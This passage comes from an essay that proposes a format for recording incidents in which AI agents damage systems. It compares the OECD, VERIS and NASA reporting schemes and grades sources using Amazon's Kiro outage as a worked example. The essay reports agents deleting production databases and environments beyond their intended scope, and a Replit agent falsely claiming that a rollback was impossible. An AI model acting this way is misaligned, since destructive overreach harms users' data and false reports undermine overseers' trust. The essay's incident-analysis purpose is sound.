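A blank field is ambiguous, because whoever compiled the record may have searched and found nothing or may never have looked. "Unpublished" is a better entry when someone probably has the answer, since a reporter then knows whom to ask. "Unknown" is better when probably no one has it, for instance because the model's maker deleted the session after 30 days. Neither entry should count as evidence that a safeguard was missing.

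The compiler should save a dated copy of every page the record relies on, because companies can edit a post without notice, as Amazon apparently did with its post about the March outages. The record should also disclose its own corrections, showing the date, the old entry, the new entry and the reason for each.

### Three existing formats

The most obvious starting point is the OECD's form for reporting any kind of AI harm. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) selected 29 of the 88 criteria in four existing resources. Ten appeared in at least three of the resources, and the other 19 filled gaps. Seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country and the system's name and version are optional,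 so a valid report of a deleted database could omit all of them.

The form would not have exposed the disagreement over Kiro. Its options for the AI's link to an incident include "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", which covers incorrect system configuration. An employee could have chosen "direct cause" and Amazon "human error", both within the instructions, and the form has no field for the evidence behind either choice. Its question about the reporter's relation to the incident also captures affiliation better than firsthand knowledge. An engineer who had watched Kiro's session and a colleague who had only heard about it would probably both tick the box for people who work at the organization that developed the system.

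The question in the OECD's form that comes closest to covering permissions and approvals is about the system's level of autonomy. However, Perset and colleagues designed the form for everything from self-driving cars to medical tools, and they expect others to adapt it. They suggest that particular settings may need further guidelines, for example to collect information about causes from people with privileged access. The fields proposed here could extend the form in this way. If compilers reused the OECD's lists of harms and industries, their records would stay comparable with those of other AI incidents.

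Security teams have an older format, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), which the telecommunications company Verizon maintains. Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) explains that VERIS describes an incident by its actors, their actions, the assets involved and what happened to those assets. Actors are external, internal or partners, and actions fall into seven categories, including hacking, misuse and error. An analyst entering the Kiro interruption would probably choose an internal actor, an error (a category that includes misconfigurations) and a loss of availability. Each choice is defensible, but the resulting record would match Amazon's account and leave out the agent.

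VERIS does have features worth copying. In the version in *vcdb-merged.json*, an incident can be marked as confirmed, suspected, a near miss or a false positive, and many fields accept "Unknown". The timeline has separate entries for discovery and containment. But *Incident Tracking and Reporting*, a California state guide based on VERIS, shows that one confidence rating covers the whole incident. A rating of "medium" for Kiro would hide the fact that Amazon confirmed the interruption but not the deletion. Status has the same problem in the case of the lost Swedish television season, because the loss was real but the agent's role in it was a false positive. Verizon has considered recording the sequence of events in a future version 2.0.

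NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others, and had received 2,068,784 by the end of 2023. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event into one record, and an analyst may call the reporter to clarify a point. NASA (2017) notes that multiple reports provide more than one person's perspective. A merged record of the PocketOS deletion would include Crane's account of the session and Railway's account of the request.

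Merged reports can still be wrong. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify or validate the reports it receives. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, even senior pilots who fly into turbulence, for example, often misjudge how far the aircraft dropped, as the flight recorder later shows. People may also file reports to protect themselves, and many events go unreported. The FAA therefore recommends the reports for finding hazards but advises against using them to work out trends.

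NASA also passes urgent warnings from the reports to airports, manufacturers and others who can act on them. From 2008 to 2017, 17 percent of the responses to these warnings disputed the facts, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* (2018). Some objectors were presumably defending their own equipment or procedures, so the figure doesn't measure how often the reports were wrong. It suggests that factual disputes are common even when the reporter is a professional with little to gain, and that a record should have room for a reply.

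### Grading the sources

Intelligence services often rely on people they cannot name, and since the 1940s many have used the Admiralty scale to grade a source and its information separately. Dragos's *STANAG 2511* reproduces the definitions NATO adopted in 2003.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
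| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's past record, with F for a source nobody has used before. A claim gets a 1 only if the analyst is certain that the information comes from a different source than earlier reports did. It gets a 2 if the analyst cannot guarantee independence but the claim seems well established. Railway's confirmation could therefore raise a claim to 1, but ten articles that copy Crane's post could not.

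NATO instructs analysts to grade a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information, and the Replit deletion shows why. Lemkin had already complained of false reports from the agent, so D is a reasonable reliability grade. But the agent's statement that it had deleted the database should get a 1 for credibility, because Masad confirmed the deletion. Its statement that a rollback was impossible should get a 5, because the rollback worked. A single grade for both statements would be wrong for at least one of them.

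The scale has well-known weaknesses. *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical critique of intelligence methods, reports that most sources get a B2, which signals confidence without exposing the analyst to much criticism. It also relays the objection that the grades do not distinguish first-hand from second-hand information. For example, if an Amazon engineer with a reliability of 0.9 repeats a rumour about Kiro from someone with a reliability of 0.5, the resulting reliability is only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

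OpenCTI, a platform for organizing information about cyber threats, offers a scale that addresses this objection. Its grades depend on whether the source witnessed the event, inferred the information from other facts, or passed it on without checking. Adding such a label to the Admiralty grade would help in assessing claims from unnamed employees, if the newspaper reports whether they saw the session or read about it.

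*From Unreliable Sources* also explains why independence can matter more than reliability. Two people who have never communicated have a one in ten million chance of guessing the same seven-digit number, even if neither is trustworthy. The phrase "delete and recreate the environment" is fairly specific, so it would be hard to dismiss if two employees had supplied it without reading the same postmortem.

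NATO's definitions also favour whichever account appears first, because information that tends to conflict with earlier reports is graded 4, or "doubtful". TV4's denial that AI had deleted its programme would have started with a 4 simply because Aftonbladet published first. Compilers should grade conflicting accounts as if they had arrived on the same day.

Readers may also misinterpret the grades. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts to rate information that carried Admiralty grades. Participants' repeated ratings were most consistent when the two grades were moderately close. They were less consistent when one grade was high and the other low, as in the D1 for the Replit agent, or when both were high or both low. Each grade should therefore come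 with a short written explanation.

### The Kiro outage as a worked example

The two main sources in the Kiro record are unnamed employees quoted in the Financial Times and Amazon itself, through its post and its statements to the press. Outsiders have to grade the employees F because they don't know the employees' access, independence or motives. The newspaper knows who they are and might grade them B. Amazon had the logs and the internal postmortem, but it was also selling Kiro. C is a reasonable grade for Amazon because its statements were literally defensible, but its phrase "entirely false" needed a later clarification that changed the meaning.

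The numbers in this example follow a working rule. A claim gets a 1 if both sides made it, a 2 if the other side's words or conduct partly support it, and a 3 if only one side made it and nothing outside that side's account settles whether it is true. Where both sides agree, the table gives the better of their two letters.

| Field | Entry | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One event; the Amazon Q Developer incident has its own record | C1 |
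| Date of event | December 2025 | C1 |
| | Middle of the month; exact day unpublished | F3 |
| Date of discovery | Unpublished | None |
| Date of disclosure | 20 February 2026, in the Financial Times | A1 |
| Service | AWS Cost Explorer | C1 |
| Region | One of two in mainland China, according to AWS | C3 |
| Duration | 13 hours, according to employees | F3 |
| | "Brief", according to Amazon | C6 |
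| Users affected | Number unpublished; no customer inquiries, according to Amazon | C3 |
| Agent | Kiro | F2 |
| Model, version and tools | Unpublished | None |
| Task | "Certain changes"; instruction unpublished | F3 |
| Access | A role with broader permissions than expected; exact permissions unpublished | C2 |
| Approval | No second person's approval required | F2 |
| | Kiro asks by default; setting in force unpublished | C3 |
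| Action | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment; command, target and time unpublished | F3 |
| Causal role | The agent acted itself, according to employees | F2 |
| | AI tools were involved by coincidence, according to Amazon | C3 |
| Harm | Interruption of the service; no report of lost data | C1 |
| Recovery | Method and time unpublished | None |
| Contributing conditions | Role too broad | C2 |
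| | No second approval | F2 |
| | The agent's choice of plan: disputed | F3 |
| Repairs | Mandatory peer review for production access, in force; date unpublished | C3 |
| Copies and corrections | Attach dated copies of both accounts; AWS later placed the second event outside its business | C3 |

"Brief" gets a 6 because it cannbe checked without a stated duration. The missing second approval gets a 2 because Amazon later made peer review mandatory, which fits the employees' account but does not prove it. The agent's role also gets a 2 because Amazon confirmed that AI tools were involved and never denied that Kiro had acted.

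The facts both sides accept are enough to count the event as a production incident, but not enough to explain it. If Amazon released Kiro's session transcript or its own monitoring data, the person compiling the record would change only a few entries.

### Wording, reopening and counting

Writers of summaries need rules because most readers will never open the table. The safest approach is to name the action instead of using a general verb such as "caused". "The agent ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted the course platform's database" conveys what happened at DataTalks.Club without settling how much blame belongs to Grigorev. For the commonest words, these rules would have prevented most of the misleading headlines about Amazon:

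- Write "caused" only if evidence links a specific action to the harm and the action passes the but-for test. If other conditions pass it as well, write "contributed to" or name them in the same sentence.
- Write "involved" only with the causal role beside it. "An incident involving AI" could mean that an agent deleted a database or that an engineer read an outdated answer.
- Write "reportedly" only for claims that lack confirmation, and name the source.
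- Write "deleted" for the first loss and "lost" only for data that nobody recovered.
- Report a denial in the company's own terms. Amazon denied that AI had written the code in March, which is a narrower claim than a denial that AI played any part.

Too many qualifiers can also mislead. The AI Incident Database's summary of the Kiro event applies "reportedly" to the interruption, the deletion and even Amazon's objection. Only the deletion needed the word, because Amazon had confirmed the interruption and anyone can read its objection. A more informative summary would be: "AWS Cost Explorer suffered an interruption in one region in mainland China in December 2025. Employees told the Financial Times that it lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and has not published a log."

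A compiler should reopen a record when a source with direct access adds information, when a company changes its statement, or when someone recovers the data, but not when another article just repeats the old account. Recoveries often get less attention than losses, so it makes sense to check every record after a month and again after a year. The first check would have caught the recoveries at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. If the claim about an agent turns out to be wrong, the compiler should mark it as refuted and keep the record, so that people who find the original story can also find the correction.

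Each event should get one record, however many outlets cover it or customers it affects. The record should group articles by the original account they draw on. News stories about Kiro that only repeat the Financial Times would then be listed under the employees' account, and Amazon's rebuttal would be the second account. Two harmful actions on separate occasions should get two records even if one article describes both, so Amazon's outages of 2 and 5 March would count separately. Grigorev's duplicate resources and the deletion that followed belong in one record because they were steps in one session.

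### Objections and what the remedies cost

Companies have reasonable grounds for not publishing all of this, since an agent's instructions and software can contain customers' names and trade secrets. A company could publish the type of instruction and the permission used, and deposit the full text with an independent body. There is a precedent in aviation, where regulators chose NASA to analyse reports because, NASA says, the public trusted it and it was an intermediary between them and the industry. With confidential filing, outsiders such as journalists and researchers would have to trust the body's summary, because they could not tell if it had misread a transcript.

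Security is a more urgent concern. If Railway had published the details of its API before adding a delay to deletions, anyone with a stolen token would have learned how to destroy a customer's data irreversibly. Delaying publication avoids this, but in the meantime other customers' agents could make the same request by accident. Warning customers immediately without revealing the command, then publishing the full record after the repair, seems a fair compromise. The full record needs a fixed deadline, because otherwise a company could postpone it by never finishing the repair.

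Engineers may fear that a detailed record will be used against them. The FAA addresses a similar fear in aviation by waiving penalties for people who report their own violations to NASA. The violation must be inadvertent, the reporter must have had no violation in the previous five years and must file within ten days, and accidents and crimes do not qualify. FAA's *Business Rules* also bars the regulator from using the reports in enforcement, with the same exceptions. An employer could make a similar promise to an engineer who approved an agent's command without reading it. The promise would have to exclude deliberate sabotage, and it would disappoint any customers who want the engineer punished.

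Anonymizing incident records can make them harder to check and less useful. NASA removes names from the reports and then destroys the originals, which protects reporters well but means nobody can reopen a report to check a disputed detail. Until 1995, according to the FAA, the database left out even the make and model of the aircraft. If incident records likewise left out the names of the agent and the model, nobody could use them to find out whether one product kept making the same mistake. Records should therefore keep product names, though they can omit engineers' names. For a company as small as PocketOS, removing the founder's name would hardly hide who he was, so confidential filing may be the only real protection.

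The last objection is that a full record takes too much effort. A large cloud provider can fill in every field from its logs, but a founder who has just lost a database has more urgent things to do. NASA keeps its workload manageable by retaining basic categories for every report and fully analyzing only some. Fewer than 20 percent of reports enter NASA's database. Agent incident reporting could work similarly, with a short form for every incident and a full record for those above a threshold of harm. The short form would need the date, service, agent, action, causal role, harm, recovery and source, and would allow "unknown" as an answer.

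*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Combining the two would spare small companies most of the work, since extra detail would be optional, but it would lose information, mainly about near misses. An agent that tries to delete a production database and fails because its role lacks permission does no harm, so the attempt would get a short entry or none, even though a record of it would be one of the few pieces of evidence that a safeguard had worked.
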